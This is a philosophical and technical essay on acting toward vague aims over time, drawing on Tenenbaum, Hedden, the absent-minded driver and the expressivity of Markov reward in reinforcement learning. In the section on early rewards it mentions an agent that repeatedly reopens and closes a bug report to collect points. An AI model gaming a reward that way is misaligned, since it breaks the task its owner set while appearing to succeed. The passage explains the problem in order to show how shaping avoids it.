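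The argument depends mostly on step 1, and the clause in brackets is the weak point of that step. Suppose there is a last good moment and the baker merely doesn't know when it is. Then an orthodox theorist can treat each second of radio as a small gamble. Say the cake is worth 100 units, and the last good moment is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 seconds after four o'clock. Each second of listening after four lowers the expected value of the cake by 100/1,000 = 0.1 units. He should therefore go back at four if a second of radio is worth 0.05 units, and keep listening and forget the cake if it is worth 0.2. Both cases have a correct answer, and in the first, somebody who means to bake and dawdles past four goes wrong at a definite time. So Tenenbaum's argument requires that there be no exact deadline, or no exact values for the cake and the radio, and ignorance of the deadline isn't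 enough.

The theory's starting point has also drawn criticism. Philosophical Inquiries (2023) published a symposium on the book, with comments by Sarah Paul, Chrisoula Andreou, John Brunero, Erasmus Mayr and Matthias Haase, and replies by Tenenbaum. One difficulty is that people sometimes haven't begun the action they will later reason from, as when a person intends to build a house next year but has done nothing about it. Tenenbaum treats this intention as a gappy action that begins with a gap. Haase (2023), in *Tenenbaum on instrumental reason and the end of procrastination*, asks how something with no active part so far can be an event in the outside world, which is what Tenenbaum says an action is. The question is fair, but it doesn't affect the argument about the radio, because the baker has already turned on the oven.

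### Is there a best place to stop?

Other critics dispute the claim that no setting on the dial is best. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, whose proposal Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss at length, give the woman a trial period. She tries the settings in various orders, gives each a description such as "slightly painful" or "moderately painful", and then sees how often she used each description for each setting. Since she can easily tell the first setting from the last, these frequencies must differ between some neighbouring settings. She might say "slightly painful" in 96.3% of her trials at one setting and "moderately painful" in the rest, but say "slightly painful" in only 96% at the next. Arntzenius and McCarthy think she should take this small drop as evidence that the second setting hurts more. A turn of the dial then adds to her expected pain, and at some point another $100,000 will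 no longer make up for it.

Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that she may care only about how she feels now, and that the words she would use on other occasions don't create a difference now. They also offer a case with no hidden differences. Suppose that damage from smoking doesn't build up, and that each cigarette carries the same small chance of causing cancer. If the chance were, say, 1 in 10,000, 100 cigarettes would carry a risk of about 1%, and 20,000 cigarettes a risk of about 86%. Plenty of people would accept the first risk and refuse the second. But each cigarette offers the same pleasure at the same risk, so on the orthodox theory, a smoker with stable preferences must smoke at every opportunity or never. The same goes for a driver who speeds a little when she is late, or a parent who skips the child's car seat on a short trip.

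This shows that Arntzenius and McCarthy's solution can't cover every case. It is less damaging to orthodoxy in general, because the all-or-nothing result depends on assuming that the ten-thousandth cigarette is as enjoyable as the first. If the first few are worth more to somebody, she can smoke those and stop without breaking any orthodox rule. If they are all worth the same, an orthodox theorist can say that anyone who thinks smoking 20,000 isn't worth it has underestimated the harm of smoking one.

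Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, defends orthodoxy in another way. The *sorites*, or paradox of the heap, starts from the claim that one grain can't make the difference between a heap and a non-heap. If we accept this for every number of grains, we can start with a heap, remove grains one at a time, and prove that five grains are a heap. Philosophers disagree about what vagueness is, but most agree that the general claim is false. Some grain does make the difference, although which one is unknowable or perhaps indeterminate.

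Elson thinks that puzzles about vague projects depend on the same mistake. He borrows Richard Tuck's example of a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones to guide him in the hills, before dark. One stone never makes the difference between a cairn and a non-cairn, so there never seems to be any point in starting. In a precise version of the case, a cairn takes exactly 15 stones, each stone takes half an hour, and there are ten hours of daylight. The cairn is worth 200 units of utility, and the shepherd loses 4 units for each stone because he misses television while he moves it. Building takes 7½ hours, so he should watch television for 2½ hours and then start, for a gain of 200 − 60 = 140. Maximising utility gives a sensible answer here, so Elson concludes that the trouble in the original case comes from vagueness, not from maximising.

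For the self-torturer he builds a similar model, in which each turn of the dial brings 5 units' worth of money and the cost of the pain grows by about a third. A few values from his formula show what happens:

| Setting | Value of the money | Cost of the pain | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 45 | 13.1 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| 11 | 55 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| 16 | 80 | 97.3 | −17.3 |

This woman should stop at 10. A real person's preferences aren't so exact, so her peak is a vague zone. But "one more turn is always better" is then false in the same way as "one grain never matters", and a maximiser has no reason to go on to the end. Elson suggests that she should stop somewhere in the zone, because anywhere outside it she definitely hasn't done the best she could, while inside it this is indeterminate.

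This is almost the same practical advice as Tenenbaum and Raffman's, since on both accounts she should stop somewhere in the middle and no point there is special. Elson disagrees with them about a woman who goes on to the end. On his account, at least one of her turns was a mistake, even if nobody could say which mistaken turn came first. He admits that his reply assumes the usual view of heaps and doesn't address how steps she can't feel could add up to agony, which is a problem for everyone.

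Tenenbaum gives two replies to objections like this. First, repeated gambles such as the smoker's produce a similar puzzle with no vague boundary. Second, if a turn just past the peak is a mistake in the series, it must also be a mistake for Barry, who is in the same pain but gets only one offer.

Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016), is happy to accept that consequence. He argues that if 100 turns together aren't worth the money, then at least one of them isn't worth it either, even considered alone. We can see why by writing U(k) for the value of being at setting k with the money earned so far:

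U(100) − U(0) = [U(1) − U(0)] + [U(2) − U(1)] + … + [U(100) − U(99)].

If the left side is negative, at least one bracket on the right must be negative. This holds for any numbers, so the only way to avoid the conclusion is to deny that each setting has a single number. Tenenbaum and Raffman do deny it, since no numbers fit preferences that run in a circle. But then they have to explain why pain, of all things, shouldn't have a number, or at least a place on a scale. Chappell suspects the phrase "a relatively pain-free life" has misled them. Suppose the phrase clearly applies up to 19 points of pain and clearly doesn't apply from 25 up. It would be absurd to mind the 6 points from 19 to 25 more than the first 19, merely because an English phrase stops applying somewhere in that range.

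He seems to be right about pain. If Barry were close to agony, he might sensibly refuse the $100,000 for one more injection, even if he couldn't feel the difference. So the book is a better foundation for non-supervenience than the self-torturer, which is a poor one even though it made the problem famous.

### Aims that are graded and aims that are unfinished

Chappell also rejects the book as an example of a vague aim. In *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) he argues that most of the aims philosophers call vague are really *graded*. A writer wants her book to be better rather than worse and finished sooner rather than later, so every improvement counts for something, not just those that carry it past a blurry threshold of "good enough". A person who wants a restful night wants more rest rather than less. The shepherd wants stones that he will notice from a distance, and he will either notice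 them or not. The only exception Chappell allows is for whims. For example, a child on her first flight may long to be inside a cloud, and it may be vague whether the plane was ever fully inside one.

This is a good correction. It means that at many moments the writer does lose something by reading another article, because her book will be slightly worse or slightly later. But an aim can be graded without having a number for every outcome, and Chappell himself allows that quality and speed may not trade off precisely. If they don't, an idle Tuesday may be neither better nor worse than a working one, and the same may be true of each day that follows. By the end of the year, her result can still be clearly worse than one she could have had.

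Haase lists three kinds of indeterminacy in Tenenbaum's account of aims: the content of an aim may be vague, the agent may not have settled how well she wants to do, and her first idea of the aim may fail to rule out results she would not accept. In Tenenbaum and Raffman's example of the third kind, a friend who owns a vanity press publishes someone's collected Facebook posts as a book. That wasn't the book the author set out to write, but she had never thought to exclude it. Chappell's scale of better and worse doesn't help much here, because part of writing a book is finding out what kind of book it is, and until then the writer doesn't have the scale.

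### Acceptable to whom, and when?

Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, agrees with Tenenbaum that some ends are vague and that maximising is sometimes impossible, but she wants more than "good enough". If the self-torturer finds a₀ satisfactory and would find a₂₀ great, something has gone wrong if she stays at a₀ because it is satisfactory. Andreou proposes that when there is no best option, a rational agent must choose one squarely in the highest category available. A bad option is therefore acceptable when the only categories are bad and terrible, but a satisfactory one isn't when a good one is available. This looks like a clear improvement, because it rules out stopping too early without requiring an exact ranking.

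She also doubts that the failed writer was rational at every moment. At a quarter past three he has a document called "book" open on his screen and is reading a web page. He may already be frittering away his life, even though nothing he completes in that moment is irrational. Similarly, someone who turns on an oven to bake a cake is already making a cake, even if a fire prevents them from finishing it. Frittering away his life is incompatible with his aim, so on this account he is irrational at that moment.

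Andreou thinks this is compatible with non-supervenience, because the longer activity explains what is wrong with the moment and not the other way round. But if every failure of this kind contains such moments and no success does, then the two bakers did differ at some moment, and non-supervenience fails. Her point about explanation still holds, and it matters more to an onlooker. Somebody who saw the man only at a quarter past three would see him reading a web page, and would need to know a good deal about his habits and the rest of his year before calling that a failure.

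Mayr's worry is about the agent's own point of view, because Tenenbaum wants his principles to guide people while they act as well as to assess them afterwards. In *The action-guidingness of rational principles and the problem of our own imperfections*, Mayr (2023) imagines that he intends to read *War and Peace* over the summer but would rather go swimming each day. The requirement to take sufficient means never requires him to read now. If he wanted coffee and didn't mind which kind, he would at least have to pick one of the coffees on offer, but his plan to read the novel doesn't constrain him even that much on a given day.

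Mayr adds a case from Tenenbaum's book, in which Tenenbaum starts to write a book but spends the first days watching far too much football. He notices the pattern, sets himself some rules, and finishes. Tenenbaum says he was never irrational, because his actions produced a decent book, and not by accident. Mayr finds it more natural to say that he was irrational at first and then corrected himself. While watching football, Tenenbaum couldn't have known whether he was being irrational, since that depended on what he would do later. As Mayr recognises, Tenenbaum could reply that the principle guides the whole pursuit over time, through the writer's understanding that he has to do enough. That is true, but this understanding is not much help when he has to decide whether to write or watch football at a given moment. This objection is the hardest to answer, because it stands even if Tenenbaum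 is right about everything else.

Part of Tenenbaum's theory can at least reduce the problem. He calls the ability to do enough over time, without instructions for each moment, *practical judgment*. A perfectly rational agent would have plenty of it and need nothing more. The rest of us adopt *intermediate policies*, such as writing 2,000 words a week or, more strictly, 300 words a day. A strict policy makes it easier to see whether you are keeping up, but it also rules out more, including taking off an unexpectedly sunny day in March. Even a rule of working from nine to seven leaves room for one more short break, and then another. Tenenbaum thinks this is part of why procrastination is so hard to avoid. People do discount the future, but each delay would also have been all right by itself. A daily word count gives the writer a target she can clearly miss on a given day, but she could meet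 it every day for a year and still not have the book she wanted.

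## Is an agent to be judged moment by moment or over the whole stretch?

Tenenbaum blames the baker for wasting his afternoon, but not for any single moment of it. Many philosophers reject such verdicts because people only ever decide at particular times, using what they know and want at those times. Brian Hedden defends an especially strict version of this view, which he calls *time-slice rationality*. A time-slice is a person as she is at one moment, and Hedden thinks we should assess one person's time-slices much as we would different people.

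### Hedden's case for the moment

*Time-Slice Rationality* begins with an example that seems to count against Hedden's own view. Fickle Frank, a physicist, believes one interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, a second by mid-morning and a third at lunch, although he has learned nothing new. Frank seems irrational, but physicists at a conference in Frankfurt can hold a dozen different views without any of them being irrational. This suggests that people have to agree with their earlier selves in a way that they don't have to agree with one another.

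Hedden thinks the real difference between the physicists at the conference and Frank is in their evidence. The physicists have different evidence from one another, and if they all had the same evidence, they would all have to believe the same thing. Frank has the same evidence all day, so at most one of his views can be the right response to it, and he is mistaken whenever he holds another. We can find each mistake by comparing his belief at that time with the evidence he has then.

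The theory consists of two claims. *Synchronicity* is the claim that what attitudes you ought to have at a time doesn't directly depend on your attitudes at other times. The past can still matter indirectly, for instance through a memory. *Impartiality* is the claim that your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes should play the same role in your thinking as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. The paper covers only belief, but Hedden takes the same view of action in his book *Reasons without Persons*.

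One of Hedden's arguments comes from puzzles about personal identity. A woman steps into a teletransporter in New York, which scans her body, destroys it, and builds one exact copy in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. Now suppose the copy in Los Angeles gets new evidence. If we know all the evidence she has, we can say what she should believe without first settling whether she is the woman from New York. But a rule requiring people to update their own earlier beliefs applies to her only if the New York woman's beliefs were hers. Hedden concludes that the rules of rationality shouldn't mention identity over time.

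Hedden's other argument concerns access to the past and uses a story by Frank Arntzenius. You travel to Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea, depending on a coin toss. If you go by sea, the guardians will replace your memory of the trip with a false memory of the mountains when you arrive. Suppose you go by the mountains. On the road you are certain of this, but once you arrive you should be only 50% confident, since you would have the same memory if you had come by sea. Under *conditionalization*, the standard rule for changing beliefs, you change them when you learn something. You learn nothing relevant on arrival, so by this rule you should stay certain. He thinks that what you ought to believe depends on your perspective, and that an experience you can no longer draw on isn't part of it.

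The usual argument for conditionalization is that a bookmaker can exploit anyone who breaks it. Suppose a woman thinks a racetrack is as likely to be dry as wet, and gives a horse a 75% chance of winning if the track is dry. But if she learns that the track is dry, she will give the horse only a 65% chance. The bookmaker pays her a cent today to take the first two bets below. If the track turns out dry, he pays her another cent to take the third.

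| | Track wet | Track dry, horse wins | Track dry, horse loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $0 | +$25 | −$75 |
| Bet 2 | −$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| Bet 3 | not offered | −$35 | +$65 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Each bet is exactly fair by her own figures when she takes it, so the extra cent makes it worth taking. But she loses $5 whatever happens. Hedden replies that this has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither betrayed the other. We don't usually call either prisoner, or the pair, irrational. He thinks we should say the same of today's woman and tomorrow's, and that to assume otherwise is to assume that time-slices of one person are special, which is the point in dispute. He can still criticise her beliefs, since the same evidence can't support both 75% and 65%.

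Abelard Podgorski objects that reasoning takes time, so there may be rules for reasoning that no momentary state can satisfy. Podgorski (2016) argues that such rules could exist even if Synchronicity were true. Hedden, in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, allows that there may be requirements on processes like reasoning, as long as they derive from more basic requirements on moments.

Hedden's view faces a bigger difficulty with plans. His explanation of why sensible people don't behave like Frank depends on the evidence supporting only one belief. But a couple who like Lisbon and Porto equally have no single right choice of holiday. If they change their minds every evening, each choice is as good as the last, but they never go anywhere. Once they have bought a ticket, their present situation gives them a reason to stick with one city. Until then, they seem to need to treat the fact that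 they made a decision yesterday as a reason to stick with it.

### Sticking to a plan

Edward McClennen gives them such a reason. On his theory of *resolute choice*, an agent should choose at the start the whole course of action she prefers and then stick to it. Philosophers usually test this with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which Fumagalli (2021) discusses in *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions*. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and you will be paid hours before it is time to drink and can keep the money even if you don't.

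By the afternoon, drinking the toxin will only make you ill for a day. But if you can foresee that you won't drink, you can't really intend to, and you won't get paid. McClennen and David Gauthier consider everything you stand to gain from start to finish. The best course of action you can successfully plan is to intend to drink and then drink, so they think you can rationally form the intention. Kavka and Bratman think you can't, because you will have no reason to drink when the time comes. Fumagalli thinks it depends on how far you can control your own intentions.

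Bratman does accept a norm that connects different times. According to White (2015) in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, Bratman thinks it is irrational to abandon a plan if you can foresee regretting it later. Many people who give in to temptation violate this norm, but someone who decides not to drink the toxin does not, since she will presumably never regret it.

McClennen and Bratman, like Hedden, judge a choice made at one time, but unlike him they count an earlier plan as relevant, along with the agent's present state. Tenenbaum instead judges the baker's afternoon as a whole. In *Reconsidering Intentions* (2016), he argues that special rules about when to reconsider an intention are either superfluous or wrong. He treats a policy or project as another extended action, with no rules of its own.

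White has an argument that favours Tenenbaum. Suppose a self-torturer makes no plan, assumes that he will stop in time, and goes on to the last setting. He hasn't broken any rule about revising plans, because he had none. His failure to make a plan wasn't the main thing that went wrong either, since another man could also make no plan and yet stop at a sensible setting. White proposes judging each choice by the plans it would have been reasonable to adopt at the outset, whether or not the agent adopted any. This keeps the verdict on the single choice, but it conflicts with Synchronicity, because past choices then limit what is rational now even if they have left no trace in the agent's mind.

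### Satan's Apple

Before deciding between these views, we need to know whether a choice that looks right at the time is right. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a man in Purgatory to whom God offers two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. He accepts, and as the day in Hell ends, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. He accepts again, and because God repeats the offer every evening and he always accepts, he never leaves Hell.

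His mistake is to judge each offer as though it were the only one. Accepting a day in Hell in exchange for two days in Heaven is a good choice if he then takes the two days, and a terrible one if he will go on accepting forever. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, describes two ways to account for later choices. *Possibilism* evaluates a step by what the agent could go on to do, and *actualism* by what she would in fact go on to do. If the man could stop tomorrow but won't, he should accept today's offer according to possibilism and refuse it according to actualism. (Portmore rejects both, and counts only those futures the agent could reach by responding properly to her reasons.) Either way, judging one step requires some assumption about the later ones.

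Arntzenius and colleagues then construct a harder case, in which the agent doesn't overlook anything. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and lets Eve decide whether to take each one in turn, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. She wants above all to stay in the Garden, and after that to eat as much apple as possible. God will expel her if she takes infinitely many slices, but not if she takes any finite number.

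She does better to take the first slice, whatever else she takes. If she goes on to take finitely many others, she gets more apple and still keeps the Garden. If she goes on to take infinitely many, she will lose the Garden anyway and may as well have the slice. The same is true of every slice, but if she takes them all, she loses the Garden.

Suppose slice number n is worth 1/2ⁿ and expulsion is worth −10. After n slices Eve has 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which keeps rising towards 1, but if she takes them all she has 1 − 10 = −9. Chappell argued about the self-torturer that if a finite series of steps makes things worse overall, at least one step must make things worse. Here every outcome has a number and every slice is an improvement, but the whole series leaves her worse off. Chappell's argument doesn't apply because the series is infinite, with no last slice.

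If Eve could choose all her slices at once, she should pick some large finite number. No number is best, since she could always have had one more, but many are good. She could do almost as well one slice at a time if she could *bind* herself, that is, make a decision now that fixes her later ones. Resolving to stop after a million slices would not be enough, because when she gets to the next slice she will have the same reason to take it as before. She should refuse even the first slice if she is confident that taking it would lead her to take all the rest and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all.

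But suppose Eve can't bind herself and is always sure that her present choice won't affect her later ones. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is rationally required to take every slice. To make this easier to accept, they replace her with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one slice. Adviser 37 wants only what is best for Eve, and he can't affect the others. If he refuses his slice, she has less apple and is no safer. They conclude that a person like this suffers because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational. They also reject the idea that her sequence of choices might be irrational as a whole, because people face decisions one at a time and so such a verdict couldn't motivate anyone to act.

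Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that we should reject this defence. He says that excusing a decision rule whenever it ruins only people who can't bind themselves has surprising consequences for other debates in decision theory. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* adds that somebody in Eve's position can be exploited in the same way as someone with circular preferences, even though her own preferences have no obvious defect.

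Tenenbaum's reasoning about the radio seems to lead to a different verdict. If Eve had to take every slice she would rather have, she could never stay in the Garden, so she must be permitted to refuse at some slices. Arntzenius and colleagues would answer that the threat to her larger aim is no reason to refuse this slice, because refusing it doesn't help. They seem right about adviser 37. Whether they are right about Eve depends on whether she is relevantly like a row of advisers. Hedden would say she is, and the assumption that none of her choices affects another makes her about as much like one as a single person could be.

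### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) raises the same question about plans and steps as the infinite apples do, but with a finite puzzle. A man is driving home at night along a road with two junctions. Exiting at the first is worth 0, exiting at the second takes him home and is worth 4, and passing both is worth 1. The junctions look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

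Suppose first that he can't randomise. Exiting at every junction gives him 0 and always continuing gives him 1, so he sets out planning to continue. When he reaches a junction, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. He now wants to exit, although he has learned nothing unexpected and wants the same things as before.

If he can randomise, say by spinning a coloured wheel, he can continue with probability p at each junction. A trip is then worth

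V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Nine typical trips on this plan look like this:

| What happens | Trips | Junctions he sees | Payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exits at the first | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Exits at the second | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Passes both | 4 | 8 | 1 |

He sees 15 junctions, of which nine are first junctions and six are second ones. When he finds himself at a junction, he should therefore be 60% confident that it is the first. Suppose he now considers switching to a new probability p, for this junction and for the next one if there is a next one. His expected payoff is

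0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p).

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to 2/3. So he seems to have a reason to exit more often than he planned. But if he followed this reasoning at every junction, he would get only V(1/3) = 1 per trip.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. When the driver is at one junction he can't decide what to do at the other, and he knows that whatever reasoning is right at one is right at both. He should therefore hold his behaviour at the other junction fixed at 2/3 and ask only what to do here. If this is the first junction, continuing is worth ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 4 = 2. The comparison is then:

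- continue: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6
- exit: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

He can't improve on his plan, so he has no reason to drop it. If he continues with probability q at the other junction, continuing here beats exiting by (4 − 6q)/(1 + q). The numerator is the slope of V at q, so the difference is zero when q is the best plan. The calculation that favoured 1/3 was wrong because it changed his probability of continuing at both junctions but kept the 60% that came from his old plan.

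The driver's estimate of what the trip is worth still rises, from 4/3 before he leaves to 1.6 at a junction, because the longer trips pay better and take him through two junctions instead of one. Piccione and Rubinstein report that Joseph Halpern and Adam Grove noticed that he would accept 4/3 to give up the trip before setting out but refuse the same offer on the road. This affects what he would pay for the trip, but not what he should do at the junction.

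In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein question why the driver should treat a change of mind as a single event, when he will soon be in exactly the same position again. If he instead assumes that he will repeat his current choice at any later junction, the only plan he won't want to revise is to exit with probability 5/9. That plan is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, less than the 4/3 he could have had.

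They also imagine that the driver runs a computer program at each junction, which outputs "continue" with probability 2/3. He can type Y to accept this, or N to replace the program for the rest of the trip with one that uses another probability, such as 1/3. If he believes that he would have typed Y at any earlier junction, N is now worth 1.8 and Y only 1.6, even though he controls both junctions. But the N key is a new option, and the best plan at the start would use it too. If he types N a quarter of the time, a trip is worth 1.375, slightly more than 4/3. Always typing Y is therefore no longer the best plan, and the driver at the junction is right to object to it.

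Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* points out that the driver's two decisions are linked only because his memory is imperfect, which might be due to amnesia or limited storage space. A computer program could be in the same position.

However, each step can be right given the plan even when the plan is not the best one. This happens if we change the payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for passing both. A driver who always continues gets 2. One who always exits knows, when he sees a junction, that it is the first, and that if he continues he will exit at the next one and get 0. He is therefore right to exit, even though he gets only 1. Aumann, Hart and Perry accept that the driver can coordinate his choices only at the planning stage, before he leaves.

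Correct arithmetic removes the conflict for the man in Purgatory and for the original driver, but it leaves Eve and the driver who always exits worse off than they could have been. That driver would do worse by changing one of his choices but better by changing both. Hedden would call this bad luck, as with the two prisoners, and it is hard to call it anything else when an agent's choices have no influence on one another. The baker's choices do influence one another. If he gets up from the radio, he will probably stay in the kitchen long enough to measure the flour, and if he never gets up, it isn't because he had no way to commit himself to baking in advance.

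## Can a score for every step express the aim of the whole?

A fair score for the baker's decision to get up from the radio must give him some credit for the flour he then measures. Reinforcement learning has an exact way of doing this. Researchers have also proved that some aims can't be turned into the usual kind of score for single steps.

Researchers usually start from the *reward hypothesis*, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004. It holds that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. Researchers still build on this hypothesis. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026), for example, examines how much the policy of a perfect reward maximiser reveals about its environment. If the hypothesis is true, one number per step is enough to express the aim of winning at chess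 or of keeping a software project in good shape.

### Scoring a step by what follows it

Replacing the outdated component took three steps, with rewards of −1, −1 and +10. For an agent that always finishes, the values of the three states were 8, 9 and 10. Let V(s) be the value of state s under some policy, and let Q(s, a) be the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy after that. The *advantage* of the action is the difference:

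A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

An agent that stops before reading any code gets 0, so under the best policy stopping has an advantage of 0 − 8 = −8. Studying the code has an advantage of (−1 + 9) − 8 = 0. Stopping therefore has a higher immediate reward than studying (0 compared with −1), but its advantage is lower by 8.

These step scores leave nothing out. The *performance difference lemma*, which researchers usually credit to Sham Kakade and John Langford (2002), compares any two policies. If J is the return that a policy can expect from the start, then

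J(new) − J(old) = E[A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + …],

where the advantages are those of the old policy and E is the average over runs of the new one. The proof takes two lines. An advantage is, on average, r + γV(next state) − V(present state), where r is the reward for the step. When we add these up along a run, with the discounts, every V cancels except the first, and what remains is the return of the run minus V(s₀).

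The agent that drops the job half the time before the last step has a value of 3 at the start, which is 5 less than the best. Its first two steps have an advantage of 0. At the third step, switching over has an advantage of 0 and dropping the job has an advantage of 0 − 10 = −10, so the average is −5. The lemma therefore attributes the whole loss to the third step.

However, an advantage depends on the policy it is measured against. Suppose an agent stops in every state, so that every state has a value of 0. For this agent, studying the code and writing the new component each have an advantage of −1, so both look like mistakes. The only improvement is to switch over once the component is written, which has an advantage of +10, but the agent never gets that far. If a trainer corrects that choice, the advantage of writing the component rises to −1 + 10 = 9. Once the trainer corrects that choice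 too, the advantage of studying the code rises to −1 + 9 = 8. Each correction makes sense by itself, and together they produce the best policy.

In a task with finitely many states that the agent can tell apart, any policy that isn't the best can be improved by changing the choice in a single state. The driver who always exits was stuck because his junctions looked alike, so he couldn't change his choice at only the second one.

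So a step score, like a value, can express the whole aim if somebody computes it from the whole. People who score an agent by hand seem to do something similar. According to a study by James MacGlashan and colleagues, the rewards people give tend to depend on the agent's whole policy, not only on its current state.

### Early rewards that leave the aim alone

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) points out that rewards serve two purposes. They define the task, and they can also guide an agent step by step as it learns the task. The second purpose can interfere with the first. If the owner of the software project gives the agent 1 point for every bug report it closes, the agent can earn any number of points by repeatedly reopening and closing the same report.

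Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a safe way to add breadcrumbs in 1999. The trainer gives every state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. This is *potential-based shaping*. Without discounting, an agent that earns 1 point for closing a report now loses 1 for reopening it. Over a whole run the additions cancel in the same way as the values did in the lemma. If the end of the task has a potential of 0, they sum to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did in between. Every run from the same start gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays as it was.

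The best potential for the component task would be the values themselves:

| Step | Original reward | Addition | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study the old code | −1 | 9 − 8 = +1 | 0 |
| Write the new component | −1 | 10 − 9 = +1 | 0 |
| Switch over | +10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Stop at the start | 0 | 0 − 8 = −8 | −8 |

The new rewards are the advantages under the best policy. A judge who looks only at the next reward will now always approve the right step. But a trainer who knew these values would already have solved the task. In practice the potential is a guess, and a bad guess may slow the agent's learning, but it doesn't change which policies are best.

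### An aim that no step reward can express

So far the rewards were given, and the only question was how to spread them over the steps. Abel and colleagues ask whether suitable rewards exist in the first place. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who will maximise whatever reward she gives him. They let Alice describe her task in any of three ways:

- as a set of acceptable policies, which should all score equally well and better than every other policy
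- as a partial ordering of policies, in which some are great, some are bad, and she may leave others unranked
- as a partial ordering of runs, which can convey instructions such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least get to the halfway point within twenty"

Alice has to use a *Markov reward*, which depends on the present state and action (and perhaps the next state) but not on anything earlier. Markov rewards are standard, and rewards that depend on the whole history are much harder to learn from because the number of possible histories grows quickly. Abel and colleagues prove that, for each way of describing a task, there are some tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction the agent picks.

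The software project has aims like this. Say the agent has to write two help pages, and the owner wants the same spelling on both, either British or American. The state is the page the agent is working on. Let b₁ and b₂ be the rewards for British spelling on the first and second page, and a₁ and a₂ the rewards for American spelling. If the two consistent policies are both best, with a return of M, then

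b₁ + γb₂ = a₁ + γa₂ = M.

The two policies that mix the spellings have returns of b₁ + γa₂ and a₁ + γb₂. These add up to 2M, because they contain the same four terms as the returns of the two consistent policies. Neither can be more than M, since M is the highest return, so both are exactly M. Any rewards that make both consistent policies best therefore make the mixed ones best too. Letting one consistent policy score a little higher than the other doesn't help, because the mixed pair still has the same total as the consistent pair.

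The lemma extends this to any number of pages. If "always British" and "always American" are both best from every state, then both spellings have an advantage of 0 in every state. Any mixture of the two consists of steps with an advantage of 0, so it scores as well as the best policy. The owner cares about how two steps relate, but each reward depends on only one of them.

Alice can find out whether her task has this problem. Given the environment and a list of acceptable policies, a program can compute how often each policy is expected to visit each state and take each action there, with later visits discounted. The return of a policy is then a weighted sum of the rewards, so "this policy beats that one" becomes a linear inequality. The program doesn't need to compare the acceptable policies with all the others. It is enough to compare them with those that differ from an acceptable policy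 in a single state, because any series of one-state improvements that leads from a bad policy to the best one has to pass through these. A standard method, linear programming, then either finds suitable rewards or shows that there are none, in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. (If Alice may use only a fixed, finite set of reward values, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method for all cases.)

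Abel and colleagues ran this test on small random environments, usually with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. The expressible share fell as the sets grew larger, and fell sharply as the policies in a set became less alike. That fits the spelling example, where the two acceptable policies differ on every page. More sets were expressible when the acceptable policies only had to outscore the others and didn't have to score the same as each other. The researchers warn that these trends may not hold in other environments, but the experiment shows that inexpressible tasks aren't just rare exceptions.

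### What it costs to remember

The owner can get consistent spelling if the state includes the agent's first choice. The three states are then the first page, the second page after a British first page, and the second page after an American one. A reward of 1 for matching the first page, and 0 for everything else, gives both consistent policies a return of γ and both mixed policies a return of 0.

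Here the agent has to remember only one two-way choice, which at most doubles the number of states. But if thirty such choices all matter later, there are 2³⁰ possible memories, more than a billion, and the agent may have to learn what to do for each. Someone also has to know in advance which parts of the past will matter.

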